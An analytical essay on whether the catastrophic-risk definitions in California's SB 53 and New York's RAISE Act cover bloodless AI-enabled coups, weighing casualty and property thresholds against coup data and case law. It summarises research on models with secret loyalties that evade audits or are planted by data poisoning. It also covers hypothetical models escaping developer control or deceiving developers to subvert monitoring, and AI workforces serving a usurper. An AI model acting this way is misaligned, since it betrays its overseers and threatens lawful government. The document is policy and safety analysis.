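# Casualty and dollar thresholds in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, and seizures of power without bloodshed

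## The two laws and their definition of catastrophic risk

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act regulate the AI models that take the most computing power to train. Companies that build these models must publish how they manage "catastrophic risk", report certain accidents to state officials, and make no misleading statements about that risk. The two laws define the term in nearly identical words. A risk qualifies only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in an incident where a model does one of three listed things. The definition does not mention damage to elections, courts or legislatures. A group that used AI to take over a government with little or no killing might therefore do enormous harm and still fall outside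 most of the two laws' requirements.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version of New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The amendments, which she signed on March 27, 2026, replaced much of the original text, including its definition of the harm at issue, with California's. They also dropped an annual independent audit, a ban on deploying models that create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and a section protecting whistleblowers, according to the law firm Cooley's guide *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

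Both laws cover only a small number of companies. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any fine-tuning and reinforcement learning after the original run. Anyone who has trained such a model, or has started to, is a frontier developer. A large frontier developer is one whose corporate group had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year, and only these firms have the heavier duties. New York further limits its act to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and exempts academic research at accredited universities. It also defines a "person" by a list that ends with other nongovernmental organisations and groups, which suggests that a government agency training its own model would not count as a developer.

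### A test with two halves

The two laws define catastrophic risk in the same way, as shown by the enacted Californian text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) and the rewrite of the RAISE Act in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). It is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier developer's work on a frontier model, or its storage, use or deployment of one, will "materially contribute to" harm of a certain size. The harm must arise from "a single incident involving a frontier model doing" something on a short list.

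The size requirement is the harm threshold: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property. Exactly 50 victims would not be enough. The listed conduct is the other half of the test, and it has three entries:

- (A) the model gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- (B) with no meaningful human supervision, the model carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
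- (C) the model evades the control of its developer or user.

If D is the number of people killed or seriously injured in the incident and P is the value of the property damage or loss, an incident has to satisfy

(D > 50 or P > $1 billion) and (A or B or C).

An incident meets the definition only if it crosses the casualty or dollar threshold and also involves at least one of the listed types of conduct. If a model slips out of its developer's control, copies itself onto rented servers and does $20 million of damage before anyone stops it, that is conduct of type C, but the incident falls outside the definition because the damage is a fiftieth of the threshold. If saboteurs use a model, under close supervision, to plan the destruction of a dam, and 300 people die, the death toll is far above 50. That incident also falls outside the definition, because the model gave no help with a prohibited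 weapon, worked under human direction throughout, and remained under control.

A developer's duties begin before any disaster happens, because the term covers a foreseeable and material risk of an incident that satisfies both brackets. It excludes risks from information already public in similar form, from lawful activity of the federal government, and from combinations of the model with other software in which the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

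Cooley reads the single incident and the listed conduct as conditions on casualties and property loss alike. That seems right, since the list includes weapons of mass destruction, murder and assault, which would be odd to attach to property loss alone. But the words about a single incident come straight after "property", so one could argue that they qualify only the property loss, and that a risk of 51 deaths would count whatever the model had done. Even that reading would not help to cover a takeover with 50 or fewer casualties.

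A more consequential mistake is to read the "and" in the definition as an "or". Under both laws, a model's escape from its developer's control is a catastrophic risk only if the same incident also threatens more than 50 people or more than $1 billion of property. Gluck keeps the two halves together when she sets out the definition in *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*, a side-by-side table for the Future of Privacy Forum, but she comments that both laws define the term "to also include additional model behaviors", such as evading the developer's control. Taken literally, "also" implies that escape from control is a catastrophic risk in itself, with or without victims. The laws would then cover a model that evaded its developer's controls to help a president cancel an election, even if the incident threatened no lives or property.

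### The duties that use the term

Most of the substantive obligations in the two laws depend on this definition.

| Duty | Who owes it | Where catastrophic risk comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Publish, and comply with, a "frontier AI framework" | Large frontier developers | The framework is by definition a set of protocols to manage, assess and mitigate catastrophic risks |
| Publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model | All frontier developers | Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the part outside evaluators played |
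| Send the state periodic summaries on internal use | Large frontier developers | The summaries cover assessments of catastrophic risk from models the company uses in-house, every three months or on another reasonable schedule |
| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | Two of the four kinds of incident refer to catastrophic risk; the other two require a death or bodily injury |
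| Make no materially false or misleading statements | All frontier developers | The ban covers statements about catastrophic risk and its management; for large developers it also covers compliance with the framework |
| Protect whistleblowers (California only) | All frontier developers | The protection covers safety staff who report a substantial danger resulting from catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act |

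The most important requirement is the framework, in which a large frontier developer must describe how it sets capability thresholds for catastrophic risk, what mitigations it applies when a model reaches them, how it uses third parties to check its work, and how it reviews all this before deploying a model or using it extensively in-house. The developer must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days. Reports go to the Office of Emergency Services in California and to a new office inside the Department of Financial Services in New York. Each state's attorney general can seek civil penalties from large frontier developers of up to $1 million per violation, and the maximum rises to $3 million for repeat violations in New York.

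The incident reporting rules cover somewhat more than the definition of catastrophic risk. A developer has 15 days in California, and 72 hours in New York, to report a critical safety incident. Such incidents include theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numerical parameters that determine its behaviour) and loss of control of a model. Either is reportable if it leads to a single death or injury, so the 50-person threshold does not apply. If nobody is hurt, the remaining reportable case is a model that deceives its own developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this. A developer must report that only when the deception demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk", which depends on the same definition.

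California's whistleblower chapter protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Its definition of catastrophic risk replaces "frontier model" with "foundation model", so that smaller general-purpose models count too, but keeps the same harm threshold and listed conduct. An engineer who reports that a colleague is building a tool for rigging an election would need protection from another law, perhaps California's general whistleblower statute, which SB 53 leaves in force.

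Both laws therefore require very little of a developer for a risk outside the definition. For example, if a company suspects its next model could help a head of state purge the civil service and jail opponents on pretexts, it need not set a capability threshold for that use, test for it, or apply any mitigation. It can also leave the subject out of its transparency report and its summaries to the state. The specific ban on misleading statements would not cover a false claim that the model is useless for such purposes, although other law might, since both acts leave existing duties in place.

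The laws do offer some indirect protection against a bloodless seizure of power. Every framework must cover the security of unreleased model weights against "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". That should help against a rogue engineer who tampers with a model for political ends. It is less clear that it helps against a chief executive who orders the change, because the order may itself authorise the modification. A company could also voluntarily cover political takeover in its framework, and that promise might be binding, because large developers face penalties for failing to comply with their own frameworks. But the statutes define a framework as protocols for catastrophic risks, so a company's lawyers could argue that the addition was never legally part of the framework, and the text does not settle whether they would be right.

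### Coups, self-coups and election subversion

A coup is an illegal attempt, by people inside the state or another organised group, to seize executive power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, cites a count of more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, in which military or other elites used force or the threat of force. The threat is often enough, because the rest of the army may not fight if it believes that the plotters have already won.

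A self-coup is an unlawful seizure of further power by a leader already in office, such as a president who dissolves the legislature without authority. Davidson and colleagues call this an executive coup and treat it as the extreme end of "backsliding", in which a head of state works within the political system to remove checks on their power. Unlike a self-coup, backsliding can be lawful at every step. Election subversion means unlawfully changing, blocking or replacing the result of an election, for instance by altering the count or refusing to certify the winner. The categories overlap, since an incumbent who annuls his own defeat commits both election subversion and a self-coup.

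Any of these is a bloodless seizure of power if it kills or seriously injures no more than 50 people. "Bloodless" here means only that casualties don't exceed the statutes' threshold, so a takeover in which troops shot 30 demonstrators dead and seriously wounded nobody else would be bloodless.

### Why AI could make a takeover possible with few helpers

Seizing a state has always required many people to carry the weapons, process the arrests and keep the power stations running, and any of them may refuse. Davidson and colleagues write that even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, and that mature democracies rarely see military coups because soldiers remain loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same. They argue that AI systems better than top human experts at hacking, weapons design, strategy and persuasion could remove this dependence on other people,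 and they describe three mechanisms.

The most direct route to seizing power is a loyal AI workforce. If AI systems do the jobs of soldiers and civil servants and answer to one person, that person no longer has to persuade anybody. The army need not be fully automated, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters kept other forces from intervening. Davidson and colleagues argue that a country might build such an army because its head of state is often also the formal head of the military, and so has a respectable reason to demand obedience from its machines. It is also hard to specify in advance what a machine should do in a constitutional crisis, when different authorities disagree about what is legal, and a war scare might push the systems into service before anyone had worked this out. Outside the military, loyal AI officials could carry out surveillance and selective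 prosecution on a scale that the need for human staff has so far prevented.

A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition, built into an AI model, to serve one person or group against those it appears to serve. In the paper's most worrying scenario, a chief executive first replaces human researchers with obedient AI systems, then orders those systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. Each generation passes the loyalty to the next, until the armed forces buy one of the resulting systems. An audit at the point of purchase may come too late, since the compromised systems inside the company could already have worked hard to make their successors pass it. Outside auditors may also have weaker AI tools than the company, or too little access to its training data.

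Exclusive access to powerful AI is dangerous even if governments and armies deploy none of it. By the paper's rough estimate, the largest AI company might command about 10^23 operations per second by 2030. Estimates of the computation a human brain performs run from 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second, so the company could run between one million and ten billion copies of a human-level worker. This makes the large assumption that AI will match the brain's efficiency by then. If everyone could hire such workers, rivals would keep each other in check. But rising costs may leave only a few companies at the frontier, and automation reduces the number of employees within them who need the best models. Senior executives or officials could then direct the whole AI workforce more or less alone.

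The mechanisms can also reinforce one another. A workforce openly loyal to a company's chief can plant the secret loyalties, and a ruler with exclusive access to strategic advice can ask how to get loyal systems into the army. In one of the report's scenarios, which requires no military AI, a head of state who alone controls a superhuman AI workforce wins landslide elections through targeted messaging and prosecutes opponents selectively. He stages a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, blames a foreign power, invokes emergency powers and eventually dissolves the legislature. The cyberattack is the only step that obviously endangers life or property on a large scale.

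These arguments rest on mechanisms and scenarios, and no observed case supports them. Davidson and colleagues make no claim about how many people would attempt such a thing. In April 2025 they judged that AI was too limited to help significantly with a coup, and that it would be very difficult at that time to build a secret loyalty into a prominent AI system without anyone noticing.

Later work casts some doubt on that last judgement. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al.) reports that researchers can already train proof-of-concept secret loyalties into open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and that these loyalties evade "black-box" audits, which examine only a model's inputs and outputs. The paper also mentions a deployed frontier model that systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive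 questions. Neither finding is close to a coup. Training a downloadable model in a laboratory is much easier than getting past a large company's security, and consulting someone's views is very different from following that person's orders. But the first finding does show that passing a black-box audit is weak evidence that a model has no secret loyalty.

Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* summarises how the same paper classifies them. One scale runs from loyalties that activate on a narrow trigger to those that respond continuously to context, and the other runs from a single scripted action to whatever the model judges useful. A plotter would presumably prefer the broad end of both scales, since nobody can script a whole coup in advance. Kwon and colleagues think the threat is tractable because a secret loyalty has a particular beneficiary, which gives defenders something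 definite to look for. The culprit need not run the company. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a rough research note, considers attackers who plant the loyalty by corrupting training data. Davidson and colleagues had already urged developers to audit for secret loyalties and governments to require such precautions. Under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, a developer's framework must address secret loyalties only to the extent that they could lead to a catastrophic risk.

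Hadshar, one of the three authors, has since extended the concern beyond coups. *Extreme power concentration* (Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could concentrate power far more than anything has so far, and in an interview with Qureshi she says this could happen without a coup or a dramatic end to democracy. In the scenario she describes to 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, voters grow rich and keep voting while a handful of oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and shape what people believe. This scenario requires no coup, self-coup or election subversion, and it would be even harder to fit into statutes that require a single incident.

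A gradual oligarchy is also the version most exposed to an objection in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of civilisational risk. The paper argues that concentrated power does not by itself establish catastrophe or permanent disempowerment, and that anyone who predicts either must explain how influence becomes harmful and why the usual means of correction fail. That version needs a lot of explanation on both points. The harm of a coup is plainer, because citizens lose lawful government on the day it succeeds. Davidson and colleagues also explain why correction would fail after a coup, because machines have replaced the soldiers who would have refused and the workers who would have gone on strike. The strength of that explanation depends on how much of the army and civil service governments actually hand over to AI, and on who gives the machines their orders.

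## The casualty threshold and the death toll of coups

An incident meets the casualty part of the harm threshold when deaths and serious injuries add up to more than 50. Twenty deaths and 31 serious injuries would be enough, as would 51 serious injuries and no deaths, because the statutes give a death and a serious injury the same weight. Fifty deaths with no serious injuries would fall one short. Someone who dies of wounds a week later counts once, since the threshold is a number of people.

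Summaries sometimes get the number slightly wrong. The Future of Privacy Forum's explainer *California's SB 53* puts the threshold at "50 or more people", but the enacted text requires more than 50. A California State Assembly committee analysis from the bill's last weeks also has more than 50, while an earlier Assembly analysis has more than 100. The one-person difference in the explainer will rarely decide a case. Its more serious mistake is joining the harm and the listed conduct with "or" instead of "and".

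### What counts as a serious injury

Neither law defines "serious injury", and both also use two similar phrases. SB 53, as reproduced by AGORA, uses "serious injury" in its definition of catastrophic risk, "bodily injury" in its definition of a critical safety incident, and "serious physical injury" in a separate emergency rule. That rule requires a developer that discovers an incident posing an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury to tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. The New York State Senate bill repeats all three phrases.

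Courts often presume that a legislature that changes its wording means something different, so the absence of "physical" from the main definition suggests that a serious injury can be psychological. But courts also interpret words by the words around them, and the definition lists serious injury alongside death, which suggests physical harm. The drafters may also have been careless, since neither act gives a reason for limiting only the emergency rule to physical injury.

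Other laws in the two states define serious injury differently, so a lot could depend on how the term is read. New York's Insurance Law uses the phrase "serious injury" to decide which victims of car accidents may sue for pain and suffering. It covers fractures, significant disfigurement, and a medically determined impairment that keeps someone from their usual activities for at least 90 of the 180 days after the accident. New York's Penal Law sets a higher bar for "serious physical injury", which requires a substantial risk of death or some lasting disfigurement, loss of health or loss of function. California's Labor Code defines a "serious injury or illness" at work mainly by admission to hospital. California's Penal Code sets a lower bar for "serious bodily injury", which includes a concussion or a loss of consciousness.

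None of these definitions governs SB 53 or the RAISE Act, but a court might look to any of them for guidance. If riot police broke up a protest against a coup, killing ten people and knocking 45 others unconscious for about a minute, the casualty count would be 55 under California's Penal Code but might be only ten under New York's Penal Law.

Unlawful detention is difficult to fit under any of these definitions. Lawyers sometimes use "injury" for any violation of a legal right, which would include being jailed without cause. But if the statutes used the word that way, a rigged count would injure every voter whose ballot it cancelled, and election subversion would meet the threshold almost automatically. A legislature that wanted that result would very likely have said so explicitly. Detention can still lead to injuries that do count. A plan to hold thousands of opponents in makeshift camps,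 for example, carries an obvious risk that guards will torture some of them or that others will fall seriously ill.

Psychological harm is more likely to qualify. New York's courts have accepted that an emotional injury can be a "serious injury" under the Insurance Law if the medical evidence is good enough, so a judge might count post-traumatic stress in people who survived a mock execution. But ordinary intimidation may work without causing a diagnosable condition, for example when a threatening phone call leads a judge to drop a case. And because the duties apply before any harm occurs, a developer would have to forecast diagnoses, which few companies would attempt without a clear instruction.

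A self-coup with 5,000 arrests, closed newspapers and frightened judges would probably produce a casualty count close to zero, unless the arrests turned violent.

### What coup datasets record about deaths

Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, define a coup attempt as an illegal and overt attempt by the military or other elites inside the state to remove the sitting executive. They set no minimum death toll, partly to distinguish coups from civil wars, and write that although many attempts have sparked civil wars, "most are bloodless". They appear to mean that nobody dies, which is stricter than this report's use of "bloodless". They make the remark while defending their definition and give no percentage, but it implies that the typical coup kills far fewer than 50 people.

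Violent coups can also fall short of the casualty threshold. In Ivory Coast in January 2001, dissident soldiers attacked the presidential residence and seized the state broadcaster before loyal forces drove them out, and the fighting killed at least six people. The failed attempt in Guinea-Bissau in February 2022 also killed at least six. Casualties abroad seem to count under both laws, since neither definition says where the victims must be. This matters because coup attempts continue in other countries. The online version of Powell and Thyne's data lists one in Niger on August 29, 2026.

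Being more precise than "most" requires a death toll for each event. *Coup d'État Events, 1946-2018* (Marshall and Marshall, 2019) has a variable for people killed during the coup or as a direct result of it, including executed leaders and plotters, with 999 entered where reports give no figure. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* at the University of Illinois has the largest collection, with 1,161 events between 1945 and early 2026, but its description of the data mentions the fate of the deposed leader and no overall death toll. In *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy*, Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz (2021) say their own dataset will include the level of violence, but do not discuss it in the article. Their comparison of existing datasets is the source of the 1950–2017 counts below.

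| Dataset | Events | Rule for a successful coup | Information on deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powell and Thyne | 475 coups in 1950–2017, of which 235 succeeded | Plotters hold power for seven days | No minimum toll; "most are bloodless" |
| Marshall and Marshall | 530 coups in 1950–2017, of which 210 succeeded | New executive rules for one month | Number killed, where known |
| Albrecht and colleagues | 477 military coups in 1950–2017, of which 229 succeeded | Plotters hold power for ten days | Level of violence, planned |
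| Cline Center | 1,161 events from 1945 to early 2026: 472 realised, 408 attempted, 281 conspiracies | Not compared here | Fate of the deposed leader |

The share of coups with more than 50 deaths, calculated from Marshall and Marshall's variable, is only a rough guide to the statutory threshold. The calculation has to exclude events coded 999, because that code marks a missing figure, not 999 deaths. The variable also includes executions that took place some time after the coup, which may not legally belong to the same incident. A more serious problem is that it leaves out the injured, who count fully under the statutes.

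Leaving out the injured makes a large difference. A coup with K deaths and w seriously injured survivors per death passes the threshold when K × (1 + w) exceeds 50. With one such survivor per death, 26 deaths are enough; with two, 17; and with four, 11. The share of coups with more than 50 deaths is therefore a minimum for the share with more than 50 casualties, at least among events whose toll is known. The two shares could differ widely, since a gun battle in a capital city usually wounds more people than it kills.

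The choice of definition also affects how deadly coups appear. Powell and Thyne compiled candidate events from 14 earlier datasets and discarded 153 because they were insurgent fighting. One was the 1981 offensive by El Salvador's FMLN rebels, who urged soldiers to defect but had no support from inside the state. Including such events would make a dataset's average death toll much higher and the dataset less informative about coups.

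More important for these two laws, the main datasets contain little information about deaths in self-coups. Powell and Thyne removed 52 events in which leaders extended their own power, such as the Syrian premier Khaled el-Azm's attempt to rule by decree after he dissolved parliament in 1962. Marshall and Marshall only mark the years in which self-coups happened, separately from the list that contains the death tolls. The Cline Center includes self-coups, but its description gives no overall toll. The datasets can also omit purges. In December 1964 South Vietnam's generals dissolved the provisional legislature and arrested political leaders, but Powell and Thyne do not count this as a coup because the generals left the president in place.

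These gaps probably make seizures of power look more violent than they are. An incumbent who already commands the police does not need to take government buildings by force, and an official who alters an election count may not need armed men. This is an inference from how such seizures work and cannot be confirmed with the data on coups.

Death tolls are also a poor guide to how much a seizure of power damages lawful government, because they depend heavily on how much resistance there is. According to Marshall and Marshall, clashes between protesters and security forces in Bangladesh in late 1990 killed 70 people and injured 500 before President Ershad resigned, which they classify as a resignation under popular pressure. The deaths during those clashes were more than enough to cross the threshold, while a general can take over a government without causing any.

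### The argument from later violence

A defender of the statutes can reply that average death tolls are irrelevant because the duties concern risk. A developer must manage a "foreseeable and material risk" of more than 50 casualties, and a risk can be material even if the harm is unlikely. Most coups may be bloodless, but some kill many people, and nobody can be sure in advance which ones will. On this argument, a model that could substantially help a coup presents a risk of mass casualties, whatever the plotters intend.

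The argument is good. Suppose a developer estimates a one in 1,000 chance each year that someone will use its model in a serious coup attempt, and a one in ten chance that such an attempt would cause more than 50 casualties. The combined risk is one in 10,000 a year. Neither act sets a minimum probability for a risk to be material. A company that took a risk of this size seriously for a biological weapon would find it awkward to ignore the same risk for a coup, although it could point out that a pandemic would kill many more than 50 people.

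Civil war is the most obvious way a quiet plan could end in mass casualties. Powell and Thyne cite the Bangladeshi coup of 1975, which they say began 25 years of violence. De Bruin (2016) reports in a project description, *How Coups Escalate to Civil War*, that roughly a quarter of civil wars start when a failed coup leaves the security forces divided. The share of failed coups that lead to civil war is a different figure, which depends on how many of each there were. If there had been 120 civil wars since 1950, to take a round number, 30 would have started this way. Powell and Thyne's data for 1950–2017 contain 240 failed attempts, so the chance for each would be about one in eight. That would still be a substantial risk, and most civil wars kill far more than 50 people.

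The risk also varies in ways that a developer could investigate. De Bruin argues that coups are most likely to escalate where several independent security forces are stationed near the centre of power. A developer selling its model to a government with a regular army, a presidential guard and a separate interior ministry force in the capital would have specific reason for concern.

Repression is the other route, and it can follow a coup that succeeds without a fight. Derpanopoulos, Frantz and colleagues found in *Are coups good for democracy?* that some coups in autocracies led to democracy, but more often a new authoritarian regime took over and state violence against citizens increased. In *Repression after Coups*, Aaskoven and Bjørnskov also found that coups in Latin America and the Caribbean since 1920 tended to increase repression. The increase was greater when the coup removed a left-wing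 government, which they attribute to the ability of organisations that support such governments to mobilise large numbers of people.

*Differences Matter*, a study in the *European Journal of Political Economy* of coups from 1960 to 2010, is more relevant to the overthrow of a democracy. It measures respect for physical integrity rights, which usually means freedom from torture, political killing, disappearance and political imprisonment. Respect for these rights fell when a coup replaced a democratic regime with a non-democratic one, although the effect faded over time. Civilian-led regimes were more repressive than military ones in the year after a successful takeover. This matters for AI-assisted coups because a company executive or elected head of state who seized power would be a civilian.

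Not every coup leads in this direction. Dahl and Gleditsch, in *Popular Mobilization Makes Democracy More Likely After a Coup*, find that the prospects for democracy are better when citizens demonstrate. Albrecht and colleagues find that successful coups by officers outside the political elite sometimes bring down an authoritarian regime and create an opening for democracy, whereas coups by senior insiders rarely do. More repression also does not necessarily mean more than 50 casualties. A country's score for physical integrity rights can fall because the new government jails its opponents, and the statutes do not count imprisonment alone as a casualty.

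How much these findings help the defender depends on three terms in the definition that neither act explains. "Foreseeable" should be the easiest to satisfy. Courts generally ask whether someone could have anticipated the kind of harm, and don't require that they foresaw each step. Since several studies link coups to repression, a developer could hardly claim that it couldn't have anticipated such violence. It could still claim that it had no reason to expect anyone to use its model for a coup, but that claim will get weaker as models become more capable and more officials use them.

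Nobody has the numbers needed to judge whether the risk is "material". The studies show that repression rises on average, but this does not give the probability that a particular coup will cause more than 50 casualties. A developer could estimate that probability from the record for a given type of regime, or decide that the uncertainty is too great and leave coups out of its assessment. Leaving them out will be tempting because the developer writes the first assessment itself.

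The phrase "materially contribute" leaves room for the argument because the model need not be the main cause. It is also looser than the wording of the original RAISE Act, which the Future of Privacy Forum explainer says required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. If a model plans the takeover and later selects protesters for arrest and directs the drones that fire on them, it clearly contributes to their deaths. But if it only drafted the emergency decree, and soldiers shot demonstrators six months later on a general's orders, a court could well decide that the general's decision broke the causal link between the model and the deaths.

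Deaths during the takeover itself, such as those in a street battle between rival units, therefore fit the casualty test easily. Deaths in a civil war after a failed attempt fit it less well, and deaths from years of repression after a successful one fit it least well. Even if the deaths satisfy all three expressions, the harm must also arise from a single incident and involve one of the listed types of conduct. Deaths spread over months or years are hard to describe as one incident.

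AI could also change the historical pattern the argument relies on. In De Bruin's account, coups lead to civil war when the security forces divide. In the coups that Davidson and colleagues describe, machines that obey the coup's leaders replace the soldiers who might have taken the other side, so there may be no split and no war. The takeover would then be both more complete and less bloody. But machines would also fire on a crowd when human soldiers might refuse, which could make later repression much deadlier. It is impossible to tell from past coups which effect would be larger, because they all depended on human troops.

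Even a developer that accepts the argument in full could reduce the risk of more than 50 casualties, as its duty would require, without making coups any less likely. It might train its model to refuse to plan an attack on demonstrators but still let it draft emergency decrees and lists of officials to dismiss. De Bruin observes that scholars of civil-military relations concentrate on the reasons coup leaders have to avoid escalating violence. A model that advised plotters on how to keep the army united and prevent unrest would lower the risk of casualties and probably improve the coup's chances of success.

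## The billion-dollar threshold and what counts as property

A takeover that hurts almost nobody can still cross the harm threshold if it causes more than $1 billion in "damage to, or loss of, property". A bloodless seizure of power seems more likely to meet this condition than the casualty threshold, because whoever captures a government gains control of land, buildings, equipment and money worth far more than $1 billion. Whether it does depends on what counts as property under the two laws, and on whether taking control of property illegitimately counts as a loss of it.

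The casualty and dollar thresholds are separate, so an incident with 50 deaths and $999 million of damage meets neither. Losses to different owners do seem to count together, since neither act requires a single victim. If a million households each lost $1,100, the total would be $1.1 billion. Neither act limits the property to one state or country, adjusts the dollar threshold for inflation, or explains how to value what is lost. The lack of a valuation method could matter in a coup, because a parliament building might cost $2 billion to rebuild but have no market price.

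### Intangible property and the equity exclusion

Both laws define property as "tangible or intangible property", so bank balances, patents and trade secrets can count, but the definition doesn't help a court distinguish property from other things people value, such as a vote. The only other guidance is that a loss in the value of equity (an ownership stake in a company, usually in the form of shares) is not damage to or loss of property. This rule appears in section 22757.16 of California's Business and Professions Code, in AGORA's copy of SB 53, and in New York's section 1423, in the New York State Senate's *Loss of equity* (2026).

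California repeats the exclusion in its whistleblower chapter (Counsel Stack, *California § 1107.2*, 2025). That chapter doesn't define property, but the exclusion would be pointless there unless property included intangible things like shares. The chapter also defines critical safety incidents more broadly than the rest of SB 53 does, so theft of a model's weights qualifies if it leads to damage to or loss of property, however small. The broader definition protects more employees but doesn't expand what they can report on.

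Neither act gives a reason for excluding share prices, but it is probably that counting them would make a dollar threshold nearly meaningless. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion of market value in February 2023 after an advertisement showed its Bard chatbot making a factual error about a telescope. But the exclusion also removes the quickest and most visible measure of what investors think a coup will cost. If a self-coup knocked 5 percent off a stock market worth $1 trillion, shareholders would lose $50 billion, none of which would count toward the threshold.

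The exclusion covers only a loss of value. If a new regime confiscates a family's shares in a bank, the family has lost the shares themselves, and that probably counts toward the threshold. Read alone, New York's heading, "Loss of equity", would extend the exclusion to confiscation, but the sentence beneath it is narrower, and courts normally follow the text over the heading.

It is harder to decide whether a fall in the value of other assets counts as damage. One could argue that it does, because the legislatures excluded only equity. A government bond is intangible property, and if a lower market price could never be "damage to property", the legislatures would not have needed that exclusion. On this reading, a self-coup that took 10 percent off the value of $20 billion of government bonds would cause $2 billion of damage. The counterargument is that legislatures often add exclusions just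 to be safe, and that a bondholder whose bond has fallen in price still owns the same bond. The first argument has better support in the text, but it would also count every fall in house prices and currencies as damage, and a court might hesitate to go that far. A default is a much easier case, because the bondholder no longer gets what the government owed.

### Sorting the costs of a takeover

| Cost of a seizure of power | Does it count towards $1 billion? | Why |
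|---|---|---|
| Destroyed buildings, vehicles and equipment | Yes | This is physical damage to property |
| State money moved into the plotters' own accounts | Yes | The state no longer has the money |
| Companies, land or shares confiscated without payment | Probably | The owner loses them even if they remain intact |
| Government debt that the new rulers refuse to pay | Probably | A right to repayment is intangible property |
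| Existing contracts cancelled, or business licences revoked | Disputed | The holder may own the right, but its value is uncertain |
| Lower prices for bonds, houses or the currency | Disputed | The exclusion mentions only equity |
| The cost of rerunning an election | Disputed | The state spends money, but gets an election for it |
| Output, wages and investment that never come about | Disputed, and probably not | Nobody owned them yet |
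| Lower share prices | No | Both laws exclude them |

State money is a harder case than the table suggests. Suppose a general takes over a treasury that holds $30 billion and uses it to pay soldiers and civil servants. The money belonged to the state until he spent it on the state's own employees. He had no right to make that decision, but it is hard to say that the state lost property until he moves some of the money to himself or his friends. The same is true of the army's tanks and the presidential palace. A coup can therefore transfer control of nearly everything a state owns without causing any loss in the statutory sense.

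One could answer that the money belongs to the lawful government, so a usurper who spends it is taking it from that government. Foreign governments sometimes act on a similar view. After the Taliban took Kabul in 2021, the United States froze about $7 billion that Afghanistan's central bank kept in New York. But a freeze doesn't change who owns the money, and it is a foreign government's decision, so it is awkward to treat as a loss caused by the takeover itself.

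Cancelled contracts more plausibly count as lost property. California's Civil Code includes obligations, business goodwill and rights created by statute among the things a person can own, so a supplier whose contract the new rulers cancel can argue that it has lost property. The loss is probably smaller than the contract's price, because a supplier that no longer has to deliver anything loses only its profit. On a $2 billion contract with a 10 percent margin, that is $200 million. The argument doesn't extend to contracts that investors would have signed if the coup had not happened, because nobody yet had a right to them.

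### Whether public office is property

If an office were property, election subversion would always involve some loss of property, because the rightful winner would lose the office. The leading case against treating an office as property is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Taylor and Marshall v. Beckham (No. 1)* (1900), which arose from a disputed election for governor of Kentucky.

In the official returns of Kentucky's November 1899 election for governor, the Republican William Taylor had 193,714 votes and the Democrat William Goebel had 191,331. Taylor took office. Goebel contested the result before the legislature, as the state constitution allowed, and alleged among other things that the previous governor had sent soldiers with Gatling guns to Louisville to frighten Democratic voters. Taylor's side alleged that the legislators had rigged the drawing of lots for the boards that heard the contest.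 The legislature declared Goebel the winner. He died on February 3, 1900, and his running mate, J. C. W. Beckham, took the oath as governor and sued to remove Taylor, who refused to hand over the executive offices and the state's records.

Taylor and his running mate argued that the legislature had deprived them of their offices without due process of law. The Fourteenth Amendment protects life, liberty and property, so much of their case depended on an office being property. The majority held that public offices are "mere agencies or trusts, and not property as such". It added that an official's salary is payment for work already done, and that even a constitutional ban on cutting the salary doesn't make the office property. The Court also refused to consider whether Kentucky's people had lost the republican form of government that the U.S. Constitution guarantees, because it regarded that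 guarantee as a matter for the political branches. It therefore treated the private claim to an office separately from the public's claim to lawful government, and granted relief on neither.

Justice Brewer, joined by Justice Brown, disagreed about property. He accepted that an official has no right to stop the state from abolishing an office or cutting its pay. But he thought that when the office and salary stay the same and two people dispute who gets them, the office should count as property between those two. He cited four earlier cases in which the Court had dealt with similar disputes without treating the lack of property as an obstacle. He would still have ruled against Taylor, because he thought the legislature had given Taylor due process. Justice Harlan, in a separate dissent, wrote that illegally depriving Taylor of the office would injure both him and the people of the state.

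Some state courts had gone further than Brewer. In *State ex rel. Bryan v. Patrick*, an 1899 dispute over who should run a railroad company, North Carolina's highest court treated an office as property with the same protection as more tangible things. The court abandoned that line of cases four years later, in *Mial v. Ellington*.

Even if a court preferred Brewer's view, it would make almost no difference to whether the dollar threshold is met. The obvious way to value an office is by its salary. The president of the United States earns $400,000 a year, or $1.6 million over a term, so a loss of over $1 billion would require the salary from more than 625 terms. A usurper would value the presidency mainly for its power, and Brewer did not suggest that the winner of an election owns that power.

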